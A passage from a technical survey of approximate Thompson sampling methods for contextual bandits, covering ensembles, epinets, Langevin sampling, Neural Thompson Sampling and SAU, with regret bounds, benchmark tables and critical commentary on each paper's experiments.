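members, its regret exceeds that of exact Thompson sampling by at most ε per round, times the gap between the best and worst actions. For K = 10, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this requires about 79,000 members. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, list the proof as incorrect.

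Later work replaced the result. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) proves a bound on regret, averaged over the prior, that matches the rate of exact Thompson sampling once the ensemble has about KT/d members, where d is the number of features. With ten actions and ten features, that is about one member per round. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduces the required size to order d log T, but its regret bound is of order d^(5/2)√T, a factor of d worse than Thompson sampling's d^(3/2)√T.

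Janz and colleagues removed that factor while keeping the size at order d log T. Their proof requires that, for each direction of the feature space, at least a tenth of the members are optimistic in every round. A member is optimistic in a direction if its noise raises its estimate far enough there. For a single direction, the chance that too few members are optimistic in any round of the run falls exponentially with the size of the ensemble, and the required size grows only with log log T. Most of the required size comes from covering every direction at once. The proof uses a grid of directions that must become finer as T grows, with roughly T^(d/2) directions in it, and the required size depends on the logarithm of that number, which is of order d log T. As in the theorem for approximate posteriors in linear bandits, the noise has to be larger than in an ordinary posterior.

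They also proved that an ensemble can be too small. If the learner may choose any action in the unit ball and the ensemble has d/2 members or fewer, there is a problem on which regret is at least T/4 with probability at least one half. Each member starts as a random vector, and the learner's first action points along one of these vectors. Every later estimate is a combination of the starting vectors and past actions, so it stays in the subspace that the starting vectors span. With 20 features and ten members, every member's estimate is zero in at least ten of the 20 dimensions, and the learner never explores those dimensions to correct it.

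*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) brings the sufficient size closer to this limit. Roughly d log d + d log log T members suffice for a modified algorithm when the dimension d is large enough relative to the number of rounds T. This size depends very weakly on T, since log log T rises only from 2.2 at 10,000 rounds to 2.9 at 100 million.

The constant in the theorem of Janz and colleagues is large, however. The theorem requires 2,000 × d × ln(T/δ) ensemble members, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With d = 10 features, T = 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, that is about 276,000 members. A linear model also has an exact posterior that takes less computation to sample, so *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* states that using an ensemble there has no clear advantage.

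### Guarantees for nonlinear models

Ensembles are more useful for nonlinear models. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, proved the first high-probability regret bounds for ensemble sampling in this setting:

| Reward model | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Order of ensemble size |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear | d^(3/2)√T + d⁴ | the smaller of K log T and d log T |
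| Neural network | D^(3/2)√T | K log T |

A generalised linear model passes a linear score through a known increasing function, as logistic regression does. For the neural network, D is an effective dimension, which measures how many independent patterns the network has to learn to predict the rewards of the K actions. Both results assume a fixed list of K actions with known features, so they don't cover a website where each visitor brings a new context.

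The d⁴ term comes from a warm-up phase. With 20 features, d⁴ is 160,000, more than the 10,000 rounds in the simulations. The network bound requires each layer to have at least on the order of T¹³ units, or about 10⁵² for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Such a wide network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, which makes the proof possible.

The simulations used ten members and three layers of 20 units, and regret was competitive with that of other neural bandit methods. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the width condition is very conservative. Their bound is weaker by a factor of √D than existing bounds for neural versions of Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds. They attribute this to the noise, which stays fixed for each member instead of being redrawn.

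Other experiments also suggest that ensembles far smaller than the theorems require can work. Lu and Van Roy simulated a task with 100 actions, each with 100 features, and generated the rewards with a random network of 50 hidden units. A moderately sized ensemble clearly beat dropout and both constant and decaying versions of epsilon-greedy, and dropout did worse than epsilon-greedy. In a simpler task with a single hidden unit, an ensemble of ten beat the best-tuned epsilon-greedy learner, and an ensemble of 50 had regret per round orders of magnitude lower.

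These tasks favored the ensemble because its members had nearly the same form as the true reward function and started from the correct prior, whereas a company choosing adverts would know neither the function's form nor the correct prior.

### Why joint predictions matter

Researchers usually judge a network by its marginal predictions, the probabilities it assigns to single outcomes. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which perfect marginal predictions do not help in choosing an action.

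A learner chooses among A actions. It knows that A − 1 of them give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability each time. The last action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and both cases are equally likely. The marginal prediction for every action is therefore a 50% chance of a reward of 1. A learner that sees only these predictions has to guess which action is worth investigating.

The actions differ in their joint predictions, which give probabilities for several outcomes together. Over two trials, a coin-like action gives a reward both times with probability 1/4 and exactly once with probability 1/2. The uncertain action gives a reward both times with probability 1/2 and never exactly once. Joint predictions over two trials are therefore enough to distinguish noise from epistemic uncertainty.

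Exact Thompson sampling uses this distinction without calculating it. In half of its draws, the uncertain action always gives a reward, so the learner chooses it. If the action does always give a reward, the learner wastes one round on average before trying it, losing 0.5. If the action never gives a reward, the learner loses 0.5 on its only trial. The expected regret is 0.5 in either case, for any number of actions.

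A learner that guesses makes an average of A − 1 other trials before it tries the uncertain action. If that action yields a reward, the learner loses (A − 1)/2 in reward on the earlier trials. If it doesn't, the learner loses 0.5 on the one trial of that action. The average loss is A/4, or 250 for 1,000 actions, even if the learner draws the right conclusion from that one trial.

An ensemble can represent the difference between actions whose rewards are coin flips and an action whose reward is either always 0 or always 1, when it isn't known which. All its members predict 0.5 for the coin-flip actions, while half predict 1 and half predict 0 for the uncertain action. If every member predicts 0.5 for the uncertain action too, the average prediction is just as accurate, but the ensemble no longer explores efficiently.

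The same paper credits Wen and colleagues (2022) with proving the general result that sufficiently accurate joint predictions over a number of future rewards guarantee good decisions for a variant of approximate Thompson sampling, while accurate marginal predictions do not. An approximate posterior can therefore be quite wrong about individual weights and still lead to good decisions, as long as its draws give good joint predictions.

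### How an epinet works

Training a hundred networks costs roughly a hundred times as much as training one. An epinet is a small addition to a single network that produces a different set of predictions for each random input. The full prediction is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + g(φ(x), z)·z + p(x, z).

It has these parts:

- The base network is an ordinary network with prediction μ(x). Its last hidden layer provides the features φ(x).
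- The index z is a short list of random numbers, usually from a standard Gaussian. Drawing z replaces picking a member of an ensemble.
- The learnable part is a small network g that takes φ(x) and z. For each output of the base network, it produces one number per entry of z, and multiplying these by z and adding them up gives a correction to the prediction.
- The prior part p mixes the outputs of a few small random networks, with z determining the mixture. Their weights never change.

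In each round, the learner draws z once, computes f for every action with that z, and takes the action with the highest prediction. A new z in the next round gives new predictions without retraining.

Each training step uses a batch of past rounds and several values of z, and reduces the average prediction error over both. The sum therefore has to fit the data for any z the learner draws. At inputs like those in the log, the learnable part learns to cancel the prior part, as in an ensemble with prior functions, but at unfamiliar inputs the predictions still vary with z.

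Training treats the base network's features φ(x) as fixed when it adjusts the epinet, so the epinet's errors don't alter them. Neural Linear also takes the features as given, but the epinet's prior networks can take x as a direct input. The epinet can therefore make different predictions for two contexts with identical features under the same z, which Neural Linear can't do.

An epinet does not follow Bayes' rule, and its design does not ensure that the spread of its predictions matches a posterior, so only experiments can show whether it is useful.

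### The neural bandit experiment

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* compared an epinet with five alternatives: a single network, an ensemble without prior functions, an ensemble with them, dropout, and a hypermodel, which generates a network's weights from a random index. The task had 1,000 actions, each a list of 100 random numbers. A random network with two hidden layers of 50 units determined each action's chance of giving a reward of 1 instead of 0. The actions stayed the same throughout, with no changing context.

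Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 30 runs. After every round, the learner took one training step on 128 rounds from a buffer of 10,000. The epinet had an index of eight numbers and two hidden layers of only 15 units.

The epinet had the lowest total regret and performed best at every stage of the run. It outperformed large ensembles while using orders of magnitude less computation.

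The experiment also compared regret with prediction quality on separate test problems. Better joint predictions were associated with better bandit performance, with a correlation of 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81). For marginal predictions, the correlation was −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21). This fits the coin example, but it is weaker evidence than the narrow intervals suggest because many of the data points are repeated runs of the same six methods. After tuning, most methods also made marginal predictions of nearly the same quality, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

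The task also suited the epinet, because its prior networks came from the same distribution as the network that generated the rewards. Its prior was therefore close to correct by design. The paper reports that epinets are somewhat sensitive to the scale of their prior networks. In its reinforcement learning tests, the epinet was less robust than other methods to changes in reward scale between tasks. Prior functions also mattered in those tests. An ensemble that relied only on random starting weights behaved much like a single network, while the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions were the only methods that consistently solved the largest exploration problems.

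### Recommending news and other items

In *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, Zhu and Van Roy (2023) tested epinets on records of real users. Their first dataset, MIND, comes from Microsoft's news service. It lists the stories shown to a reader at one moment and which ones the reader clicked, so they could look up the reward for whichever story the learner chose. The second, KuaiRec, contains ratings by 1,411 users for nearly all of 3,327 items.

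Researchers tested ordinary epinets on several standard networks and designed a system called Epistemic Neural Recommendation (ENR). ENR summarises the user and the item separately, multiplies the two summaries entry by entry, and computes both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate from the summaries and their product.

The table shows the average reward for ENR and for four ways of choosing recommendations that all use neural collaborative filtering, a standard recommendation network. The reward is the click rate on MIND and the user rating on KuaiRec.

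| Method | MIND, learning | MIND, new users | KuaiRec, learning | KuaiRec, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.181 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.182 | 0.178 | 2.42 | 2.31 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.209 | 0.206 | 2.55 | 2.46 |
| Epinet | 0.219 | 0.214 | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| ENR | 0.228 | 0.220 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

On MIND, ENR got 9% more clicks during learning than the best baseline without an epinet. On KuaiRec, it led by about 3% during learning and by 6% in the evaluation. The baselines included versions of neural Thompson sampling and neural upper confidence bounds that modeled uncertainty only in the last layer. On MIND, the full versions would have had to invert a million-by-million matrix, which takes more than seven terabytes of memory.

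Comparing exploration methods on the same network separates the effect of exploration from that of network design. On MIND, the ensemble got 15% more clicks than greedy choice, while epsilon-greedy gained almost nothing. Replacing the ensemble with an epinet added another 5%. ENR gained a further 4%, but it also used a different representation of users and items and a much larger uncertainty network, so this gain doesn't measure the benefit of epinets alone. On KuaiRec, an ordinary epinet did slightly worse than the ensemble with each of the three specialised recommendation networks.

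The same caution applies to the savings in data. ENR needed 62,000 interactions to reach a click rate of 0.2, 56% fewer than the 142,000 needed by the best ensemble. The best ordinary epinet needed 145,000. On KuaiRec, ENR needed 29% fewer interactions than the ensemble to reach a rating of 2.3.

The epinet's advantage in computation is clearer. On MIND, a training update took 0.16 seconds with an epinet, 0.93 seconds with an ensemble and 0.13 seconds with epsilon-greedy, all on the same network. Choosing a story took 1.2 milliseconds with the epinet, 0.8 with the ensemble and 13 with last-layer neural Thompson sampling. The epinet added only about 10,000 weights to a plain network of 760,000.

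## Sampling by noisy gradient steps

Learners usually fit a network by gradient descent. If the learner adds random noise of the right size to every step, the weights keep moving among values that are plausible given the data instead of settling at the best fit, and their position after enough steps is an approximate posterior draw. This method, Langevin sampling, trains only one network and does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian.

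### The update

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits*, used it for Thompson sampling. The loss is the squared prediction error over all past rounds plus a penalty on large weights:

L(θ) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, aᵢ; θ) − rᵢ)² + c‖θ‖².

In each round, the learner repeats the following step K times, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward under the resulting weights:

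θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2η/β) × ε.

Here η is the step size, 1/β is the temperature, and ε contains a new standard normal draw for each weight. With many small steps, the distribution of θ approaches a density proportional to exp(−βL(θ)). If the rewards have Gaussian noise of variance τ², this density equals the exact posterior when the temperature is 2τ². A higher temperature spreads the draws out more, and a temperature of zero gives ordinary gradient descent with greedy action choices.

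A single action with n past rewards shows how the noise produces the right spread. Let m be the average reward, and leave out the penalty. Each step multiplies the distance between θ and m by 1 − 2ηn, then adds noise of variance 2η/β. The spread stops changing when these two effects balance, at a variance of

1 / (2βn(1 − ηn)).

When η is very small and the temperature is 2τ², the variance of the draws is τ²/n, which is the posterior variance. The draws narrow as data accumulate because each new reward strengthens the pull towards m.

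Larger steps distort the result. With ηn = 1/4, the variance is a third too large, and if ηn reaches 1, the weights never settle into a stable distribution. The step size must therefore shrink as the log grows. Xu and colleagues divided the step size by the number of rounds.

The Metropolis correction removes this distortion. After each step, the learner compares the new weights with the old ones and accepts the move with probability

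min(1, exp(β[L(old) − L(new)]) × q(old | new) / q(new | old)),

where q is the probability density of proposing one set of weights from the other. If it rejects the move, it keeps the old weights. In the long run, the draws then have exactly the intended distribution for any workable step size. In exchange, the learner has to compute the loss on the whole log at every step.

### Too few steps

Each round starts from the weights where the previous one ended. One new reward changes the posterior only slightly, so this warm start is usually already a plausible set of weights. But if K is too small, each draw stays close to the previous one.

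In a linear model, the number of steps needed depends on how unevenly the data cover different directions, measured by the ratio κ from the guarantee of Clavier and colleagues. The step size must be small enough for the best-covered direction, so the weights move slowly in the others. For 20 features, 10,000 rounds, noise of standard deviation 1 and a 99% guarantee, the theorem of Xu and colleagues requires about 9κ steps per round. They used 100 in their experiments, which would satisfy the theorem only for κ up to about 11. In the worst case, κ grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

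A rarely taken action is a badly covered direction. Suppose c = 1, each action has its own weight, and the learner has taken action 1 in 10,000 rounds and action 2 almost never. With the theorem's step size, the draw for action 2 keeps 99.5% of its distance from the mean over 100 steps, ignoring the added noise. That share takes about 200 rounds to fall to 37%. If the draw is low, the learner may ignore action 2 for hundreds of rounds, whereas exact Thompson sampling would draw independently in each round.

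A neural network's loss can have several separate valleys that fit the data but predict different rewards for rarely tried actions. To move between valleys, the weights have to pass through values with a higher loss. Because the loss is a sum over rounds, these barriers tend to grow as rounds accumulate, and a warm start can leave the learner in the same valley indefinitely.

### Minibatch noise

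Computing the gradient on the whole log takes longer as the log grows, so learners often estimate it from a random batch of B rounds. This adds noise that the formula doesn't account for. In the single-action example, the variance of the batch noise is ηn²/B times that of the deliberate noise. With 10,000 past rewards, batches of 64 and ηn = 1/4, this ratio is 39, and the draws are about six times as spread out as they would be with the deliberate noise alone. Smaller steps reduce the ratio, but at a ratio of 1%, it takes about 7,800 steps just to shrink the starting error to 37% of its original size.

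Variance-reduced gradients are a compromise between full gradients and batch estimates. The learner occasionally computes the full gradient at a reference point and uses batches only to estimate how the gradient has changed since then. This works as long as the weights stay close to the reference point.

### Why exact draws can explore too little

Thompson sampling has a weakness that better sampling cannot fix. In a linear model with d features and no limit on the number of actions, the best algorithms have a worst-case regret of order d√T. The bound for Thompson sampling is of order d√(dT), which is larger by a factor of √d, or 10 when there are 100 features. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, a benchmark that Emile Anand and Sarah Liaw published in July 2025, credits Hamidi and Bayati (2020) with a matching lower bound.

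This happens because the estimation error can be much larger than the typical effect of a draw. The estimate is typically off by about one posterior standard deviation in each of d independent directions, which adds up to about √d standard deviations in one particular direction. If the best action lies in that direction, the learner can underrate it by √d standard deviations, while a draw typically moves its predicted reward by only one. With 20 features, a draw makes up the whole difference about once in 260,000 rounds. The proofs avoid this by widening the draws by a factor of order √d, which raises the regret bound by the same factor.

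The factor √d is a worst-case problem and is absent from guarantees that average over a correct prior, such as Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's. It also disappears if each round offers a limited number N of actions, because the error then matters in only N directions. Xu and colleagues note that their bound falls from order d√(dT) to order d√T in this case, ignoring a factor logarithmic in N.

### A bonus for optimistic models

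Feel-good Thompson sampling, which Tong Zhang proposed in 2022, makes optimistic models more probable. It replaces the loss with

L(θ) − λ Σᵢ min(b, maxₐ f(xᵢ, a; θ)).

The sum adds up the highest reward that the model predicts in each past context, capped at b per round. Suppose two models fit the log equally well, but one model's highest predicted reward is 0.1 higher on average over 1,000 contexts. With β = 2 and λ = 0.01, this difference multiplies the optimistic model's probability relative to the other's by e² ≈ 7. A model that predicts high rewards for an untried action gets this bonus without fitting the data any worse, so the learner soon tries the action.

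The bonus also distorts estimates that would otherwise be accurate. If one action looks best in every context, the loss is lowest when that action's estimated mean reward is λ/2 too high, however much data the learner has. The error is 0.25 with λ = 0.5 and 0.005 with λ = 0.01.

According to Anand and Liaw, Zhang proved that the method achieves the optimal order of regret, d√T, in linear models with exact draws. Later work smoothed the cap so that gradient-based samplers could handle it. The theory still requires a huge number of steps, which Anand and Liaw list as order dT² over the whole run with the Metropolis correction and dT⁴ without it. For 20 features and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 2 billion steps with the correction and 2 × 10¹⁷ without it. By comparison, taking 100 steps per round would total 1 million.

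### The 2025 benchmark on linear and logistic tasks

Anand and Liaw first compared these methods on simulated tasks of 10,000 rounds. The smaller linear task had 20 weights, from five actions and four context features, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the regret over ten random seeds.

| Method | Linear, 20 weights | Linear, 40 weights | Logistic, 20 weights |
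|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear Thompson sampling | 115 ± 9 | 205 ± 19 | 180 ± 53 |
| Linear upper confidence bound | 73 ± 14 | 126 ± 19 | 177 ± 42 |
| Langevin | 63 ± 10 | 129 ± 16 | 203 ± 44 |
| Langevin with Metropolis correction | 61 ± 27 | 101 ± 10 | 194 ± 77 |
| Langevin with variance-reduced batches | 73 ± 31 | 19,237 ± 15,561 | 216 ± 70 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 19,879 ± 7,454 | 31,171 ± 2,764 | 2,899 ± 678 |

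Langevin sampling had lower regret than sampling from the exact posterior, which it is meant to approximate. The settings may explain part of this. The exact method's scale parameter was 1, while the noise variance was 0.25, which would make the exact method's draws too wide. Anand and Liaw also tuned the temperature for Langevin sampling.

The Metropolis correction made no clear difference with 20 weights but reduced regret by 22% with 40. Variance-reduced batches of 64 worked with 20 weights but failed badly with 40. Anand and Liaw attribute the failure to outdated reference gradients.

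More elaborate samplers did not do better. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the weights a velocity so that they travel further between draws, had a regret of 241 on the smaller linear task. Rescaling its steps to compensate for uneven data reduced this to 90, but the same change raised the regret of Langevin sampling from 63 to 134, although it should help in theory. The increase may come from the implementation, because the paper gives two forms of the rescaled update and only one leads to the intended distribution.

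Epsilon-greedy's result is weak evidence about random exploration. The method used ε = 0.01, or about 100 random actions per run. Choosing at random in every round had a regret of about 5,010, so 100 random actions should add only about 50. Nearly all of epsilon-greedy's regret of 19,879 must therefore come from its greedy choices, which had about four times the average regret of random ones. This suggests that something went wrong in fitting the model.

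The results show no sign of the worst-case gap between Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds. If regret grew at the worst-case rates, doubling the number of weights would multiply it by 2.8 for Thompson sampling and by 2 for upper confidence bounds. The measured factors were 1.8 and 1.7.

With no such gap to close, the feel-good bonus helped little. On the smaller linear task, Langevin sampling had a regret of 63 with λ = 0.01, the same as without a bonus, and 51 ± 16 with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, regret rose to 236 and 613, and the spread between seeds grew to 186 and 340. The improvement at λ = 0.1 is only about two standard errors, and that setting was the best of several.

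### The same methods with neural networks

The main neural comparison covered six classification datasets, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. For each method, Anand and Liaw picked the better of two networks, which had either two layers of 100 units or four layers of 50. Every method took 100 training steps per round and kept all its data. Runs lasted 10,000 rounds, or 15,000 on Covertype. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds.

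| Dataset | Langevin | Langevin with feel-good bonus | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 ± 37 | 3,505 ± 2,258 | 2,658 ± 363 |
| Covertype | 7,594 ± 892 | 7,568 ± 455 | 4,629 ± 132 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 ± 41 | 2,198 ± 168 | 2,005 ± 54 |
| Mushroom | 351 ± 54 | 435 ± 120 | 154 ± 34 |
| Shuttle | 210 ± 49 | 214 ± 52 | 372 ± 426 |
| MNIST | 1,706 ± 554 | 2,882 ± 1,495 | 1,905 ± 379 |

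Epsilon-greedy and Langevin sampling each had the lower mean on three datasets, but the evidence for epsilon-greedy is much stronger. Its leads on Covertype, Magic Telescope and Mushroom are each about seven standard errors. Langevin sampling's leads on Adult, Shuttle and MNIST are all close to one standard error or less, so they could easily be due to chance.

The feel-good bonus lowered mean regret only on Covertype and Magic Telescope, and the reduction was much smaller than the spread between seeds. On Adult and MNIST, it made the results much less reliable. A larger bonus did more damage. With λ = 1, it raised the regret of another method, neural Thompson sampling, from 117 to 4,019 on Mushroom.

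### Does gradient noise already explore enough?

Anand and Liaw suggest that random batches and dropout already make a network's choices random enough that it needs only a few random actions to finish exploring, and that further noise does harm. Riquelme and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2018 to explain why their greedy network did well.

The settings are evidence against this explanation. Epsilon-greedy clearly won on three datasets: Covertype, where ε started at 0.4, and Magic Telescope and Mushroom, where it started at 0.1. On the other three, ε was 0.01. Epsilon-greedy therefore did best where it took the most random actions, at least early on. The rate must have fallen over time, because a constant ε of 0.4 on Covertype would have produced about 5,100 wrong random choices, more than the total regret.

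On Covertype, Langevin sampling also seems to have had trouble learning, regardless of what it explored. It was wrong in 51% of all rounds, about as often as a learner that always picks the most common forest type. In the last 500 rounds, it was still wrong 46% of the time, compared with 22% for epsilon-greedy. On a second version of MNIST in the appendix, it was wrong in 90% of rounds, no better than guessing among ten digits. On Mushroom, however, each method made only about one mistake in the last 500 rounds, so the difference in regret came from earlier in the run.

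An earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues makes gradient noise an even less convincing explanation. They used the same two network designs and 100 steps per round on Shuttle, Magic Telescope, Mushroom and Covertype. Over ten runs, Langevin sampling beat a tuned epsilon-greedy network on all four datasets. Gradient noise should have helped epsilon-greedy there too, so differences in tuning or implementation probably explain much of the disagreement.

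The benchmark did not run the most direct check, which would be to set ε = 0 in the epsilon-greedy network and keep everything else the same. If regret stayed the same, the random actions would be unnecessary. Training that greedy network on the full log instead of random batches, with dropout off, would then show whether regret rises without this noise. To separate exploration from learning, one could also train identical networks on the logs the two methods collected and compare their predictions for every action.

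## Sampling predicted rewards instead of weights

To choose an action, a learner needs only the K predicted rewards, not the weights behind them. It can therefore skip the posterior over weights and sample the predictions directly:

1. For each action, predict the mean reward in the current context.
2. Estimate a variance that reflects how far this prediction may be from the true mean.
3. Draw a value from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and take the action with the highest draw.

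For a single action in a linear model, sampling the predicted reward directly is equivalent to sampling the weights and computing the reward from them. If the weights have a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and covariance Σ, the predicted reward in context x is Gaussian with mean x·μ and variance xᵀΣx. With a neural network, the difficulty is finding a good variance.

### Variance from the network's gradients

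Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, calculated the variance from the gradient g of the network's prediction. The gradient lists how much the predicted reward would change if each weight changed slightly. Near the trained weights, the prediction is roughly a linear function of the weights with g as its feature vector, so the formulas of Bayesian linear regression apply:

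U = λI + (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

σ² = (λ/m) gᵀU⁻¹g.

Here m is the number of units per layer, and the sum runs over past rounds. The learner draws each action's reward from a Gaussian with the network's prediction as its mean and ν²σ² as its variance, where the constant ν sets the amount of exploration.

The gradient with respect to the output weights is, up to a constant factor, the output of the last hidden layer, which Neural Linear uses as its features. Neural Thompson Sampling extends the same regression to the weights of all layers, so it also accounts for some of the uncertainty about the features.

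Suppose λ = 1 and an action has the same gradient in every trial, with squared length m. After n trials, σ² has fallen from 1 to 1/(1 + n). In a context whose gradient is at right angles to all the earlier ones, σ² is still 1.

The matrix U has one row and one column per weight. The network for handwritten digits had about 784,000 weights, so U would have had over 600 billion entries, and Zhang and colleagues kept only its diagonal. Since U acts as a precision matrix, this is the diagonal-precision approximation from the 2018 benchmark, which makes the variance too large when features occur together. In the example above, if all p weights contribute equally to the gradient, the variance after n trials falls only to 1/(1 + n/p), which is still 0.99 with 784,000 weights and 10,000 trials. Real gradients are less even, though, and a small ν can compensate for draws that are too wide.

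### What the regret bound requires

Zhang and colleagues proved a regret bound of order D√T, ignoring logarithms, where D is the effective dimension of the problem. The proof requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as T¹³, which is unrealistic. The later bound of Sun and colleagues for ensembles has the same condition. The networks in the experiments had only 100 hidden units.

The bound can also be uninformative because D may grow with T. Its definition is

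D = ln det(I + H/λ) / ln(1 + TK/λ),

where H is a matrix that measures how similarly a very wide network treats each pair of inputs. The proof assumes that every eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0, which implies that D is at least TK ln(1 + λ₀/λ) / ln(1 + TK/λ). With 10,000 rounds, two actions, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, D is at least 190, and D√T is about 19,000, more than the number of rounds. A smaller λ₀ allows a smaller D, but the required width then grows with 1/λ₀⁴.

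The theorem also requires much more exploration than the experiments used. With a D of 10, noise with a sub-Gaussian parameter of 0.5, two actions, 10,000 rounds and a 99% guarantee, the theorem sets ν above 5. Zhang and colleagues searched only values of ν from 0.00001 to 0.1.

### Results on six datasets

The table shows the number of mistakes in 10,000 rounds (8,124 for Mushroom), averaged over 20 runs. All the networks had one hidden layer.

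| Dataset | Neural Thompson Sampling | Neural upper confidence bound | Bootstrapped networks | Epsilon-greedy network | Linear Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,093 | 2,062 | 2,097 | 2,329 | 2,155 |
| Covertype (two classes) | 2,999 | 3,012 | 3,067 | 3,334 | 4,297 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,037 | 2,033 | 2,269 | 2,382 | 2,701 |
| MNIST | 1,583 | 2,072 | 1,766 | 1,893 | 2,781 |
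| Mushroom | 115 | 160 | 132 | 323 | 643 |
| Shuttle | 232 | 339 | 212 | 682 | 1,021 |

Neural Thompson Sampling beat the epsilon-greedy network on all six datasets. However, the choices for ε were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with no mention of a decaying schedule. On Shuttle, a constant ε of 0.05 would alone explain about 420 of the 450 extra mistakes. Neural Thompson Sampling clearly beat bootstrapped networks only on Covertype and Magic Telescope, but it ran faster. It took two to three times as long as epsilon-greedy, while ten bootstrapped networks often took more than five times as long.

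When rewards arrived in batches, Neural Thompson Sampling lost much less than the upper confidence bound version. Chapelle and Li had found the same difference with much simpler models.

### Variance from past mistakes

Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Deep Bandits Show-Off*, proposed a variance that can be computed without gradients. Their method, Sample Average Uncertainty (SAU), tracks the number of times n each action has been tried and its average squared prediction error τ², where the error in each round is the observed reward minus the network's prediction at the time. The learner samples a reward for each action from a Gaussian whose mean is the network's prediction and whose variance is τ²/n.

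For an action with a success rate of 0.6, τ² is about 0.24 once the predictions are good. After 100 trials, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.049, the same as under a Beta posterior. The method also works after a run of failures, because the sum of squared errors starts at 1. If an action fails three times and the network predicted each failure exactly, the standard deviation is still 0.33.

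Zhu and Rigotti propose SAU as a direct replacement for the random actions of epsilon-greedy, since it works with any model that predicts rewards and adds almost no computation. On Mushroom, a run took 116 seconds with SAU, 113 with epsilon-greedy and 791 with Neural Linear.

SAU's main weakness is that its variance doesn't depend on the context. In the earlier example of a hidden unit that is active in 1% of contexts, Neural Linear's draws were about ten times as spread out in those rare contexts as in the others. SAU gives the same narrow spread in every context, so it explores far too little where data are scarce.

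The variance is also too small on average. In a linear model with d features per action, the exact variance averages dσ²/n over past contexts, while SAU gives about σ²/n. With 40 features, SAU's draws are about six times too narrow. But SAU did at least as well as exact Thompson sampling in simulations with 40 features, five actions and 20,000 rounds. Narrow draws do little harm when the contexts vary enough to force exploration, and the contexts in these simulations came from a Gaussian with independent features.

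For bandits without contexts, Zhu and Rigotti proved that regret grows logarithmically. They have no such result for networks.

### SAU on the 2018 tasks

Zhu and Rigotti compared SAU with four of the best methods from the 2018 benchmark on seven of its datasets. The table shows each method's regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 50 runs.

| Dataset | SAU network | Neural Linear | Exact linear posterior | Epsilon-greedy network |
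|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 26.7 |
| Statlog | 0.6 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 40.2 |
| Covertype | 27.5 | 29.2 | 36.9 | 88.9 |
| Financial | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 85.9 |
| Jester | 61.0 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 93.2 |
| Adult | 78.0 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 99.0 |
| Census | 38.8 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 85.8 |

SAU is a simple method, but it had lower regret than Neural Linear on every dataset. The two were nearly tied on Adult.

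However, the comparison with epsilon-greedy is misleading. The epsilon-greedy network did far worse here than in the 2018 benchmark, probably because its ε decayed too slowly. In the 2018 benchmark, its regret on the first four datasets was between 2% and 27%. Compared with those figures, SAU still has less than half the regret on Mushroom, Statlog and Financial, but it is no better on Covertype.

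On the wheel bandit, SAU had lower regret than Neural Linear for every δ up to 0.95. At δ = 0.99, its regret was 107% of random choice's, compared with 86% for Neural Linear. The variance formula suggests that this happens because an action's prediction errors are tiny until it earns a large reward, so its sampled rewards soon vary too little for the learner to try it again. The regret of random choice also suggests that these runs lasted only about 2,000 rounds, which may be why Neural Linear did much worse than in 2018.

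### A transformer that predicts in one pass

Neural Thompson Sampling and SAU both train a network from scratch on the bandit's own log. PFN-TS, the algorithm of Tan and colleagues, uses a transformer whose training is already complete. Such a prior-data fitted network (PFN) learns from synthetic tables:

1. A program draws a random rule that links the columns of a table to an outcome, and generates rows from this rule.
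2. The transformer sees most of the rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcome of another row.
3. After training on many such tables, its predictions approximate Bayesian predictions, with the program's distribution over rules as the prior.

The transformer takes the rows of a new table as input and makes a prediction in a single pass, without changing its weights. TabPFN and TabICL are two widely used networks of this kind, and PFN-TS uses the second version of TabICL.

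In a bandit, the rows are past contexts and rewards. The transformer predicts the next noisy reward, but Thompson sampling needs a distribution over the mean reward. *TabMGP* (2025) makes a similar point about scientific uses, where researchers want to know the uncertainty of an estimate, which TabPFN alone doesn't provide.

### Variance from moving predictions

The missing uncertainty can be recovered from how much the predictions move as the table grows. Let mᵢ be the predicted mean reward for an action in context x, given only the first i rows. For exact Bayesian predictions, the argument goes as follows:

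1. The next row leaves the prediction unchanged on average. If a learner expected its prediction to rise, it should already have raised it.
2. With unlimited data, the prediction converges to the true mean reward.
3. The uncertainty about the mean after n rows is therefore the uncertainty about how far the prediction still has to move.
4. Row i typically moves the prediction by an amount proportional to 1/i, so the variance of this movement is about V/i² for some constant V. Summed over all rows after the n-th, this gives V/n.

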